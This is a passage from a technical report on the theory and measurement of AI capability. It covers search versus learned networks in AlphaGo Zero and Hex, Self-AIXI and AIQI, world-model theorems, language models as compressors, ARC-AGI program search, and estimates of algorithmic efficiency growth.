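The 2,130-point gap between AlphaGo Zero with and without search corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to 1, although nobody could measure such odds directly. But the network alone was only 89 points weaker than AlphaGo Fan, which searched using 176 graphics processors.

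In another experiment, Silver and colleagues trained four networks with different architectures on the same games and combined each with the same search, the one used in AlphaGo Zero. Replacing the older network design with a residual one, in which signals can skip layers, added more than 600 points. Combining the separate networks for moves and positions into one added about another 600, partly because a single network needs less computation. Together, these two changes added more than half as many points as the entire search did.

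### The price of search in training compute

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search a given amount of training can replace in the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, varying network size and training length.

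The same method produced everything from random to perfect play, depending on how much compute it used. Within the range where training helped, ten times the compute added about 500 Elo points, and a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. Perfect play on the 9 by 9 board took just under three hours of training on one consumer graphics card. But each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. If that rate continued up to 19 by 19, the size of a Go board, the same card would need nearly 100,000 years.

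Jones then varied the number of positions that the finished players searched before each move, from 1 to 512. As *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) notes in a later analysis of these data, every network had trained with searches of 64 positions, so the differences between versions of the same network come only from search during play. On the 9 by 9 board, a player trained with ten times as much compute needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well. A hundred times as much training compute should therefore reduce the search needed by a factor of about 225. This trade-off holds until the search is down to a single position.

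This surprised Jones, who had expected search during play to need much less compute than training. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve play in all the positions that might come up. However, training happens once and benefits anyone who copies the finished network, while search uses more compute with every move. Search also cannot fully make up for a poor network, because each network's strength levels off as the search grows.

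The exchange rate comes from one small game with simple, known rules. The experiment does not imply that the rate would be the same for a language model that reasons at length before answering, or for an agent that first has to discover how its environment works.

### Why the credit does not divide

Before training, AlphaGo Zero used the same search as it did after training, but its network had random weights and it played at random. Search therefore adds very little to an untrained network and a great deal to a trained one, so the program's tournament rating can't be divided into 2,130 points from search and 3,055 from the network. The total isn't meaningful either, because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary.

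Much of the strength of the network without search also comes from search, because it learned from the moves that the search chose. The same is true of Ruoss and colleagues' chess network, which *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes as a search-based algorithm distilled into a network. Jones's players that examined only one position had also learned from games played with search. Removing search from a trained player therefore shows how much search helps during play, but not how much it helped in training.

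A second player trained without any search would make different moves, see different positions and end up with a different network, so this experiment would also fail to separate the effect of search from that of the network. MC-AIXI-CTW allows a cleaner test because its context trees learn only to predict the environment, not to imitate the planner's choices. The planner still affects which situations the agent encounters and can learn from.

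A network may also carry out some search internally. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* cites work on lookahead inside an older version of its own chess network, which has no separate search program. An experiment that removes the separate search program leaves any internal lookahead in place.

### Replacing a long plan with self-prediction

Catt and colleagues give a theoretical account of how learning can take over the work of planning. Their universal agent, Self-AIXI, keeps AIXI's weighted average over environments but drops the expectimax search. It has a second weighted average, over policies, which learns to predict the agent's own actions from its past actions. At each step, the agent takes the action

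$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

Here *h* is the history, ξ is the average over environments and ζ is the average over policies. *Q* is the expected reward if the agent takes action *a* now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. AIXI's choice has the same form but assumes the best possible action at every later step, and finding those actions requires the search.

Extended Tiger can illustrate how one-step choices add up to a plan, with each round of learning extending the plan backwards by one step. Suppose the agent has heard where the tiger is and then happens to stand up while exploring. It now predicts that opening the safe door will earn it 30 points, so it opens that door. After this has happened a few times, the agent predicts that it will open the safe door whenever it stands up knowing where the tiger is. It now expects a gain from standing up instead of a loss, so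 it begins to stand up on purpose. It then learns to predict that it will stand up once it has heard the tiger, which makes listening more valuable.

Catt and colleagues prove that the expected reward of Self-AIXI converges to that of AIXI under two assumptions. One is that the policies in ζ include Self-AIXI's own policy, which is hard to arrange because that policy depends on ζ. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* points out that the 2023 paper constructs no such set of policies. The later paper uses a reflective oracle to analyse the agent instead.

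The other assumption is that the agent is "sensible off-policy". After the worst action it could take next, its expected shortfall compared with AIXI must be at most 1 + α times the shortfall after its own choice, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ and γ is the factor by which rewards lose value with each cycle. If the agent could gain less than β on average by improving a single action, its total shortfall is then less than

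$$\frac{\beta}{1 - \gamma(1 + \alpha)}$$

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0, a possible one-step gain of 0.001 allows a total shortfall of up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. But with this γ, the condition is that the shortfall after the worst action be at most about 1% larger than after the agent's own choice. This is demanding, because an agent tends to know least about the consequences of actions it avoids. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds except in unusual cases.

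Kim and Lee remove the condition by making Self-AIXI act at random in a small, fixed share of cycles, so that it keeps learning about actions it would otherwise avoid. With this change, they can prove only that the agent comes close to the optimum, within a margin that depends on how often it acts at random.

Their own agent, AIQI, goes further and predicts its future rewards directly, without modeling the environment or its own policy. This can work because an agent that cannot gain by changing a single action, in any situation, cannot gain by changing a series of them. As with Self-AIXI, the agent depends on its hypotheses, and a reflective oracle can provide a set of hypotheses that includes the truth about the agent.

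The guarantee may require an enormous amount of experience. Take an agent with two actions, rewards that lose 1% of their value per cycle, and a tolerance of 0.1 on the same scale. Kim and Lee's conditions then require it to predict rewards 917 cycles ahead and to act at random in at most one cycle in 10,000. Their proof has to cover alternative plans about 390 cycles long, which the agent might carry out only by acting at random every cycle. The guarantee therefore applies only once the error in the agent's predictions falls below about 10⁻¹⁶⁸⁰. This is a worst-case calculation, and the working version of AIQI learned small games within 10,000 cycles. Still, it shows that for a method without search, the experience needed, rather than the computation, can grow exponentially with the length of the plan.

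AIQI also has a weakness that AIXI lacks. If it learns from a record of someone else's actions, it learns how much reward followed when that person chose all the later actions. An opening that wins only with expert play will look bad in a record of beginners' games, even if the agent could play the rest well. AIXI uses the same record to learn how the environment works, then plans its own later actions. Kim and Lee prove that in some environments AIQI never catches up from such a record, although AIXI does.

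Designers can also choose a point between AIXI and Self-AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines an agent that plans a chosen number of steps ahead and relies on predictions of its own behaviour after that. The agent uses one model to predict both itself and its environment, so it can treat its own actions as evidence about the rest of the world.

### When a general agent must contain a world model

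Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that agents of a certain kind must learn how their environment works, whether or not they plan with an explicit model. The term "world model" has several meanings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists generative video models, learned simulators and models that predict future observations and actions together. Richens and colleagues define the term narrowly, as a model that gives the approximate probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action.

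Their theorem has the following conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent has at least two actions and follows a fixed rule, without randomness, that picks an action from the history and the goal it has received.
- The goals are sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, where *n* is greater than 1.
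- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

Under these conditions, an outsider who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can work out every transition probability *P* with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The outsider offers the agent either-or goals. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a gate with an unknown probability. The outsider asks the agent to pull the lever 100 times and make one of two outcomes happen: the gate opens more than 60 times, or it opens at most 60 times. The agent's first action commits it to one outcome, and a competent agent picks the more likely one. The outsider then repeats the request with other thresholds. If the agent switches from "more than" to "at most" at around 70, the probability is about 0.7.

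The bound is fairly loose for short goals. For an agent with δ = 0.1 and *n* = 51, a probability of 0.5 could be off by about 0.11. To reduce the error to 0.01, the agent would have to handle about 5,600 sub-goals. For a rare event with a probability of 0.01, the possible error at *n* = 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability. Such an agent may therefore know almost nothing about rare events.

Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent may reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability if it cares only about the next step. But an agent that is competent at goals that take several steps must contain a model.

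They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more experience could handle longer goals, and the models recovered from them were more accurate. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last condition, but the average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

One objection is that a goal such as "more than 60 times out of 100" is itself a bet on a probability, so it is unsurprising that an agent that chooses well knows the odds. An agent might be very good at the things people care about without being able to place such bets. Richens and colleagues reply in part that the proof needs only a small set of *n* simple goals and that many other sets would probably work. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that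 act randomly or cannot see everything, and shows that less general agents already contain enough information for a model.

The theorem is compatible with Kim and Lee's conclusion that a universal agent needs no explicit world model. The theorem applies to agents that can pursue many goals in the same environment, whereas AIQI pursues a single reward. It also shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, and Richens and colleagues stress that the agent need not use it for planning.

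If the conditions hold at least roughly for real agents, an agent must acquire accurate knowledge of its environment to become competent at varied long-term goals, whatever planning algorithm it uses. Richens and colleagues conclude that training such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and possibly much harder. The theorem sets no limit on the computation needed to turn a model into good decisions. AlphaGo Zero was given the rules of Go, which are a perfect model of the game, and it still played 29 million games against itself to reach its final strength.

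## Trained networks as approximate universal predictors

AIXI needs a predictor, and companies train large language models to predict text. A language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Several of the researchers who developed the theory of AIXI argue that this training produces a rough but practical version of Solomonoff's predictor. If they are right, ordinary training already goes part of the way towards AIXI.

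### Good predictions make short codes

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its total log loss. If the network gave probability *p* to the symbol that came next, the loss for that symbol is −log₂ *p* bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of 1/1,024 gives a loss of ten.

The total log loss is also about the length, in bits, of a compressed file. Arithmetic coding starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual first symbol, divides that part among the possible second symbols, and so on. The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities predicted for the actual symbols, so writing down a number inside it takes about as many bits as the log loss. Anyone with the same predictor can reverse the steps and recover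 the data exactly.

The two context trees described earlier show the effect. The tree without memory gave the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 a probability of 3/128, which corresponds to a code length of 5.4 bits. The tree that looks back one bit gave it a probability of 18/128, or 2.8 bits.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, point out that the conversion also works in reverse. A compressor that shortens a string to *n* bits in effect gives it a probability of 2^−*n*. The best conceivable compressor would replace each string with the shortest program that prints it, and the corresponding predictor is essentially Solomonoff's. A network's log loss therefore falls as it comes closer to Solomonoff's predictor on its training data, but we can't infer from this how close training will bring it.

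### Learning to infer the source

A language model can adapt to a kind of text it has never seen, even though its weights normally stay fixed after training. This ability can come from training on many different sources.

Suppose a network trains on sequences of coin tosses. Half the sequences come from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and half from a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, and the network isn't told which coin produced each sequence. To achieve the lowest average loss, it has to predict heads with a probability of 50% before the first toss, 82% after one head and 89% after two. Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities if both coins are considered equally likely at the start. The network infers the coin from the earlier tosses in the sequence, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

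Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, review the general result. If ψ(τ) is the share of the training data that comes from source τ, the predictor with the lowest expected log loss is

$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{\tau} \psi(\tau \mid x_{<t}) \, p(x_t \mid \tau, x_{<t})$$

Here *x*_<*t* is the data so far, *p* is the probability of the next symbol if τ is the source, and ψ(τ | *x*_<*t*) is the probability of τ given the data. AIXI uses the same kind of weighted average, but its weights come from program lengths instead of training data. The result holds because reporting the true probabilities always gives the lowest expected log loss, and when data come from a mixture of sources, the true probabilities are the mixture's probabilities.

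A network that has learned this average is an amortised Bayesian predictor. It compares hypotheses during training, which takes a lot of compute, and can then predict quickly. The result holds if the network is large enough to represent the average and training finds it.

In small experiments, both assumptions seem to hold. Networks trained on coin tosses made the same predictions as an exact Bayesian calculation, and their internal states encoded the number of heads and tails. In a harder test, where the coin's bias changed at unannounced moments, the networks' total loss over 256 tosses differed from the exact method's by about a hundredth of a bit.

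### Training on random programs

Training data determine a network's weights, so the right data should give it the universal prior. A universal machine that runs random programs produces outputs with exactly the probabilities in Solomonoff's prior, so a network trained on enough of these outputs should become a Solomonoff predictor. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024).

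Grau-Moya and colleagues used a programming language with only seven instructions, in which every string of instructions is a valid program. Each program could run for at most 1,000 steps, use 200 memory cells and print 256 symbols. These limits avoid the halting problem. They prove that the trained predictor converges to Solomonoff's as the limits are relaxed, if the data are unlimited and training is perfect. They also prove that the programs need not be uniformly random, as long as every program has some chance of being chosen. The second result matters in practice because most random programs print nothing of interest. A better way of choosing programs increased the yield of interesting ones by a factor of 137.

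The researchers trained five kinds of network in three sizes, with 64 million sequences per training run. For comparison, they also trained networks on data from random suffix trees and on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string. The largest transformer matched context tree weighting, which is the exact method for suffix trees and the predictor in MC-AIXI-CTW. Larger networks did better on all three kinds of data.

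No exact solution is available for the random programs, so the researchers compared each network's log loss with the length of the program that produced the data, after removing redundant instructions. All the networks beat this baseline even though they never saw the programs. This is limited evidence that they approximate Solomonoff's predictor. That predictor adds up the weights of all the programs that can print a given sequence, so it would also beat the baseline, possibly by more.

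Two other results show the limits of what the networks learned. Transformers trained on random programs gained only a little accuracy on the algorithmic tasks. In the suffix-tree experiment, transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols failed on sequences of 1,024, whereas context tree weighting works at any length.

Convergence can also require a very large amount of training data, which the proof does not make apparent. With seven instructions to choose from, there are about 40 million possibilities for the first nine instructions of a program. If all seven were equally likely, 64 million samples would include each possibility once or twice on average, but a particular program of 20 instructions would come up only about once in 8 × 10¹⁶ samples. The training data needed therefore grows exponentially with program length, as AIXItl's computing time does, unless the network can generalise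 from the programs it has seen to those it has not.

The theory of Solomonoff induction does not establish whether a trained network can approximate a universal predictor. Data alone never determine a prediction, and Ebtekar and colleagues point out that this holds even for training data sampled from Solomonoff's prior. Good results on new inputs must therefore come partly from the architecture and the training method. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite evidence that networks are biased towards simple functions before any training, and *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) relates this bias to Solomonoff's prior. But training does not always find the simple solution. Shaw and colleagues designed a training objective that favours short descriptions in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2026). On an algorithmic task, this objective favoured a simple solution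 that generalised well, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find it.

### Language models as compressors

Exact comparisons are impossible for large language models, so Delétang and colleagues measured how well such models compress unfamiliar data. They fed the models Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, a gigabyte of each, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. PNG and FLAC are standard formats for images and audio.

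| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, including the size of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 | 48.1 |
| PNG | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 | 80.6 |
| FLAC | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 | 88.9 |
| Transformer trained on Wikipedia, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

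The figures for Chinchilla come from the 2026 review. The abstract of the 2023 paper instead gives 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, but the model beats PNG on images and FLAC on speech with either set. A network trained mainly on text had learned to pick up patterns in the bytes of images and sound.

The small transformer more than doubled the size of the images, so this ability must appear somewhere between a few million and a few billion parameters, or depend on more varied training data. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found in *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers* that small networks can handle several types of data if trained on all of them, but generally do poorly on other types.

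The last column matters for the comparison with Solomonoff, whose prior penalises a hypothesis for every bit of its length. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, so the model is far too long as an explanation of one gigabyte of text. In a fairer count, the sender transmits the short training program and then encodes the data while the network is still learning from them. The receiver runs the same training and gets the same weights, so the sender never has to transmit them. Almost everything in the weights beyond the training program comes from the data. Delétang and colleagues did not apply this method to their large models, because both sides would have to repeat the training.

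Later tests on audio were less favourable. The speech in the 2023 experiment had only 8 bits per sample, whereas a CD has 16. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (Long, Novack and Donahue, 2026) tested Llama 2 on 12 sets of recordings, most of them at higher fidelity, and Llama 2 did worse than FLAC on 11. FLAC reduced commercial music at CD quality to 57% of its original size, Llama 2 to 79%, and a much smaller transformer trained on audio to 54%. At 24 bits per sample, even the audio-trained network compressed less well than FLAC, possibly because the lowest bits are mostly noise, which no predictor can compress. Skill at predicting text carries over to other data, but much less reliably than the first results suggested.

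### Pretraining plus planning

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues combine these results into an argument about where current methods could lead. Self-AIXI and AIQI show that a universal agent can rely on its predictor for most of AIXI's work, and Grau-Moya and colleagues show that minimising log loss could in principle produce a universal predictor. In their argument, Genewein and colleagues treat pretraining, the initial training of a large network on internet data, as an approximation of universal prediction that improves with scale. Developers would then turn the predictor into a general agent by adding explicit planning, including search while the agent is working.

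On this argument, choosing the training data may also be a practical way to choose a reference machine. Random programs rarely print anything like a novel or a medical record, so a network trained on their output has a prior that suits few human tasks. Training on internet text gives much more weight to the patterns people care about. This makes the network less universal but far more useful, and a large part of its prior is then knowledge that people wrote down.

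The report calls its arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and says that unknown flaws in the current approach may still emerge. Its conclusion assumes sufficiently expressive models and sufficiently powerful optimisers. It leaves open how closely today's agent software matches the planning that the theory calls for, and it lists continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning as weaknesses of current models. It also acknowledges that universal AI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and that engineers may build superintelligence before anyone unifies the theory with practice.

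Engineers developed large-scale pretraining mostly without relying on the theory, which offered an explanation afterwards, and this history limits what the argument can show. The explanation applies in the limit of unlimited data, capacity and training, where many methods that are useless in practice would eventually work too. It removes one reason to expect a ceiling on capability, but it gives no estimate of what a model of a particular size will be able to do.

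### From predicting actions to choosing them

A predictor trained on records of other people's actions can also go wrong when it starts to act. For example, a doctor may prescribe a drug only after a blood test indicates a disease, but the records may leave out the test. In those records, patients who receive the drug usually have the disease and recover. A model that imitates the records may prescribe the drug to a patient it has no information about, and then treat its own prescription as evidence that the patient has the disease. Researchers call this error a causal delusion.

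AIXI avoids the error because its programs have to predict only the world's responses, so an action by itself never changes their weights. An ordinary language model predicts everything in its context, including its own earlier output. Genewein and colleagues describe a proposal by Pedro Ortega that would extend Solomonoff's method as AIXI does, by counting only the world's responses as evidence. Training such a model requires interaction with a real or simulated environment, which reinforcement learning already provides to some extent.

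The review cites tests in which earlier language models could explain perfect tic-tac-toe but could not play it reliably, even after many examples of expert play. It calls interactive performance brittle as of early 2026. The current version of *From AGI to ASI* describes much more capable agents from later that year. One translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and others found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that could let a user gain unauthorised privileges. These agents combine pretraining with further training and software that lets them act, so their success does not show how much the predictor contributes on its own.

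### Inferring programs with little or no pretraining

A few researchers have instead approached universal induction with small systems that look for a short description of each new problem. They test these systems on ARC-AGI, a series of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle has a different hidden rule, which the solver works out from a few pairs of grids and applies to a new grid. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, leaves out puzzles that brute force can solve and usually combines several rules in one puzzle.

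CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu presented in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), is a neural network with 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. It starts each puzzle with random weights and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. Training shortens a code for the known grids, and the same network then fills in the missing one. CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, but only about 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

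AlexNot, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026), uses evolutionary search, with no neural network, to find programs that compress a puzzle well. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, using about 30 seconds of processor time per task at a cost of $0.000035. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, measured 84.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026, at almost $14 per task. Gemini scored about six times as high, at about 390,000 times the cost per task. The comparison somewhat favours AlexNot, because anyone can study the public puzzles while developing a system, whereas the foundation tested Gemini on puzzles it keeps back.

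Both small systems start with built-in knowledge. CompressARC's architecture treats rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of a puzzle alike, and has special layers for shifting patterns and extending lines. AlexNot's search relies on pattern-matchers for "core knowledge", the basic concepts of movement, counting and sameness that nearly all people share. ARC-AGI's puzzles are built from these same concepts, so the built-in knowledge fits the test very closely.

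A small amount of such knowledge can eliminate an enormous amount of search. Suppose a language has 64 instructions, one of which reflects a grid, so that six bits are enough to specify it. If the same operation took 30 instructions in Grau-Moya and colleagues' seven-instruction language, it would require 84 bits, and a blind search for it would take about 3 × 10²³ times as long. The 30 seconds of processor time also exclude the work of designing AlexNot, which Case and Danger did with help from Claude, a family of large pretrained models.

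These systems show that a search for short programs can solve some unfamiliar problems with very little compute and no training data, if people supply a suitable language. The method also works outside puzzles: a variant of AlexNot recovers known differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements. But nobody has shown that it can work without building blocks that people have chosen for the domain. Case and Danger do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI, and expect more from combining symbolic and neural approaches. Together with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, AlexNot scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard.

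### Prediction or redescription

The claim that a language model approximates Solomonoff induction rules out very little by itself. Ebtekar and colleagues note that universal priors can assign any probabilities to sequences of a fixed length, depending on the reference machine. Any finite set of predictions therefore matches Solomonoff induction for some choice of that machine.

The more specific claim that trained networks behave like Bayesian predictors can be tested. In the coin example, the network gives heads a probability of 82% after one head. That probability rises to 89% if the next toss is heads and falls to 50% if it is tails. The average of these later predictions, weighted by the probability of each toss, is 0.82 × 0.89 + 0.18 × 0.50 = 0.82, the same as the current prediction. A Bayesian predictor must pass this test whenever the order of the data does not matter. Large language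 models systematically failed it in experiments by Fabian Falck and colleagues, which the 2026 review discusses.

The review replies that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only for a perfectly trained network. That is correct, but it means that any failure can be attributed to imperfect training unless the theory also predicts how far an imperfectly trained network should deviate from Bayesian behaviour. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) addresses this problem by examining which of the ideal predictor's guarantees still hold when a network only approximates it.

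Solomonoff's predictor is incomputable, so nobody can calculate how far a language model falls short of it, but comparing the model with another program can give a minimum for the gap. FLAC's source code is public, so Ebtekar and colleagues' guarantee implies that an ideal predictor with access to the web would do at most slightly worse than FLAC. Llama 2's compressed music files were nearly 40% larger than FLAC's, which suggests that the model was far from this ideal on audio. The comparison probably overstates the gap, because Llama 2 processed only 1,024 samples at a time, while FLAC works in blocks of about 4,096.

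Used in this way, the theory provides a standard that language models can measurably fail to meet. It does not predict how quickly the shortfall shrinks as developers add compute and data, so forecasts of what larger models will be able to do have to rely on measurements.

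## Measurements of compute, algorithms and agent software in current AI

Researchers estimate how fast language models improve by studying existing models, because theory does not predict the rate. They usually credit progress to cheaper hardware, higher spending, and better methods that reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, and that spending on AI hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the last ten years. They use a factor of 3 a year for algorithmic efficiency. Multiplying the three gives 11.25, which they round down to 10. On these figures, each year's combined gains are equivalent to having ten times as much hardware.

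Because the factors multiply, the fairest way to compare them is by the number of doublings each contributes. The last column of the table uses the higher efficiency estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025).

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of doublings if efficiency grows 3× | Share if efficiency grows 6× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.5× | 17% | 13% |
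| Spending on hardware | 2.5× | 38% | 29% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× or 6× | 45% | 58% |

Methods are the largest single factor in both columns, but they outweigh hardware and spending combined only in the second.

Other estimates roughly agree with the compute figures. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, compared with the 3.75 times implied by hardware and spending together. The leading companies have grown at a similar pace. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at 3 times a year. The efficiency figure is much less certain because improvements in methods can't be counted directly, as chips can.

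### Efficiency as a remainder

Economists' standard measure of technological progress is the growth in output that additional labour and capital can't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that AI researchers estimate algorithmic progress the same way. They measure how much more capable models have become, subtract what additional training compute can explain, and attribute the rest to better algorithms.

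This remainder includes everything other than training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer, since the term also covers better data. In this report's terms, some of this progress is in the data the world model learns from, rather than in how it learns.

Ho and colleagues produced their estimate in three steps:

1. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Each model gets a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.
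2. They measured how much capability compute buys when the methods stay the same. For this they used three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes.
3. They subtracted this effect from the progress of the best models over time.

The calculation assumes that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

$$C = k \log F + b$$

Here *k* is the value of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. *k* averaged 0.168 across the Llama families, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. At that rate, going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 without better methods would have taken about 500 times as much compute. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing this by *k* and taking the exponential gives a roughly sixfold efficiency gain each year.

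The weak point is *k*, which comes from only twelve models, all by the same developer. The Llama 2 family alone would give a gain of 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 family about 20×, because when compute has a smaller effect, more of the progress is attributed to methods. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1× and 50×, where 1× would mean that methods contributed nothing.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A commenter on the forum version objected that a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less. The higher figure may still be right for a company catching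 up with a wasteful leader, but it is a poor estimate of how fast the best methods improve.

### Where the gains came from

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is the source of the best-known historical estimate, a roughly 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find that gain by experiment. They removed one improvement at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same log loss.

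Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. Together, including the transformer design itself, they made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in order and carries a running summary forward. Multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100 times, even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they did not test.

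They then compared the two designs at several sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about one-eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest loss and about one twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. Extending the trend to a large training run of 2023, with about 10²² operations, gives most of the missing gain:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of doublings |
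|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and amount of data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All the other changes counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

In 2020, a group led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish recommended using most additional compute to train larger networks. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind corrected this by showing that the amount of training data should grow as fast as the size of the network.

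For a small training run of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain from better methods may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law. People with large computers have therefore gained far more from better methods than people with small ones.

These results conflict with the view of Genewein and colleagues that efficiency gains come largely from many small changes rather than from a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues have the more direct evidence, since they changed one thing at a time. But their largest network had 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure depends on extending a trend far beyond the networks they trained. They also acknowledge that nobody has put nearly as much effort into tuning LSTMs at large scale as into transformers. The two large changes still account for most of the gain even if the measured difference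 in trends is off by 25% in either direction.

Historical data cannot easily show whether the benefit of better algorithms depends on scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for methods whose advantage grows with scale and found the effect negligible. However, the compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold every year, so a statistical analysis has trouble separating improvements that came with time from those that came with scale. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may come from the steady growth of compute, which made a few inventions more and more valuable.

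Measured efficiency growth also depends on the model used for comparison. Some recent transformers use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. As these models get larger, their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at about twice that of an ordinary transformer.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation for the dependence on scale. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large computers because they expected to have them. If compute had stopped growing, they might have looked for methods that work well at small scale, but nobody knows what they would have found.

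### What Anthropic disclosed

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops Claude, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

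This is evidence for the higher estimates of efficiency. Researchers outside the companies have to guess how much compute went into a model. If they guess too high for recent models, they attribute to compute some progress that came from methods. Misjudging every model's compute by the same proportion would not affect the estimated rate.

The word "most" allows exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about the disclosure, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The strongest models could therefore still depend on the largest training runs.

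Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with algorithms being the dominant factor, because researchers need compute to find better ones. Researchers who cannot run large experiments will miss improvements that appear only at large scale, and Gundlach and colleagues expect some good ideas to look harmful in small tests.

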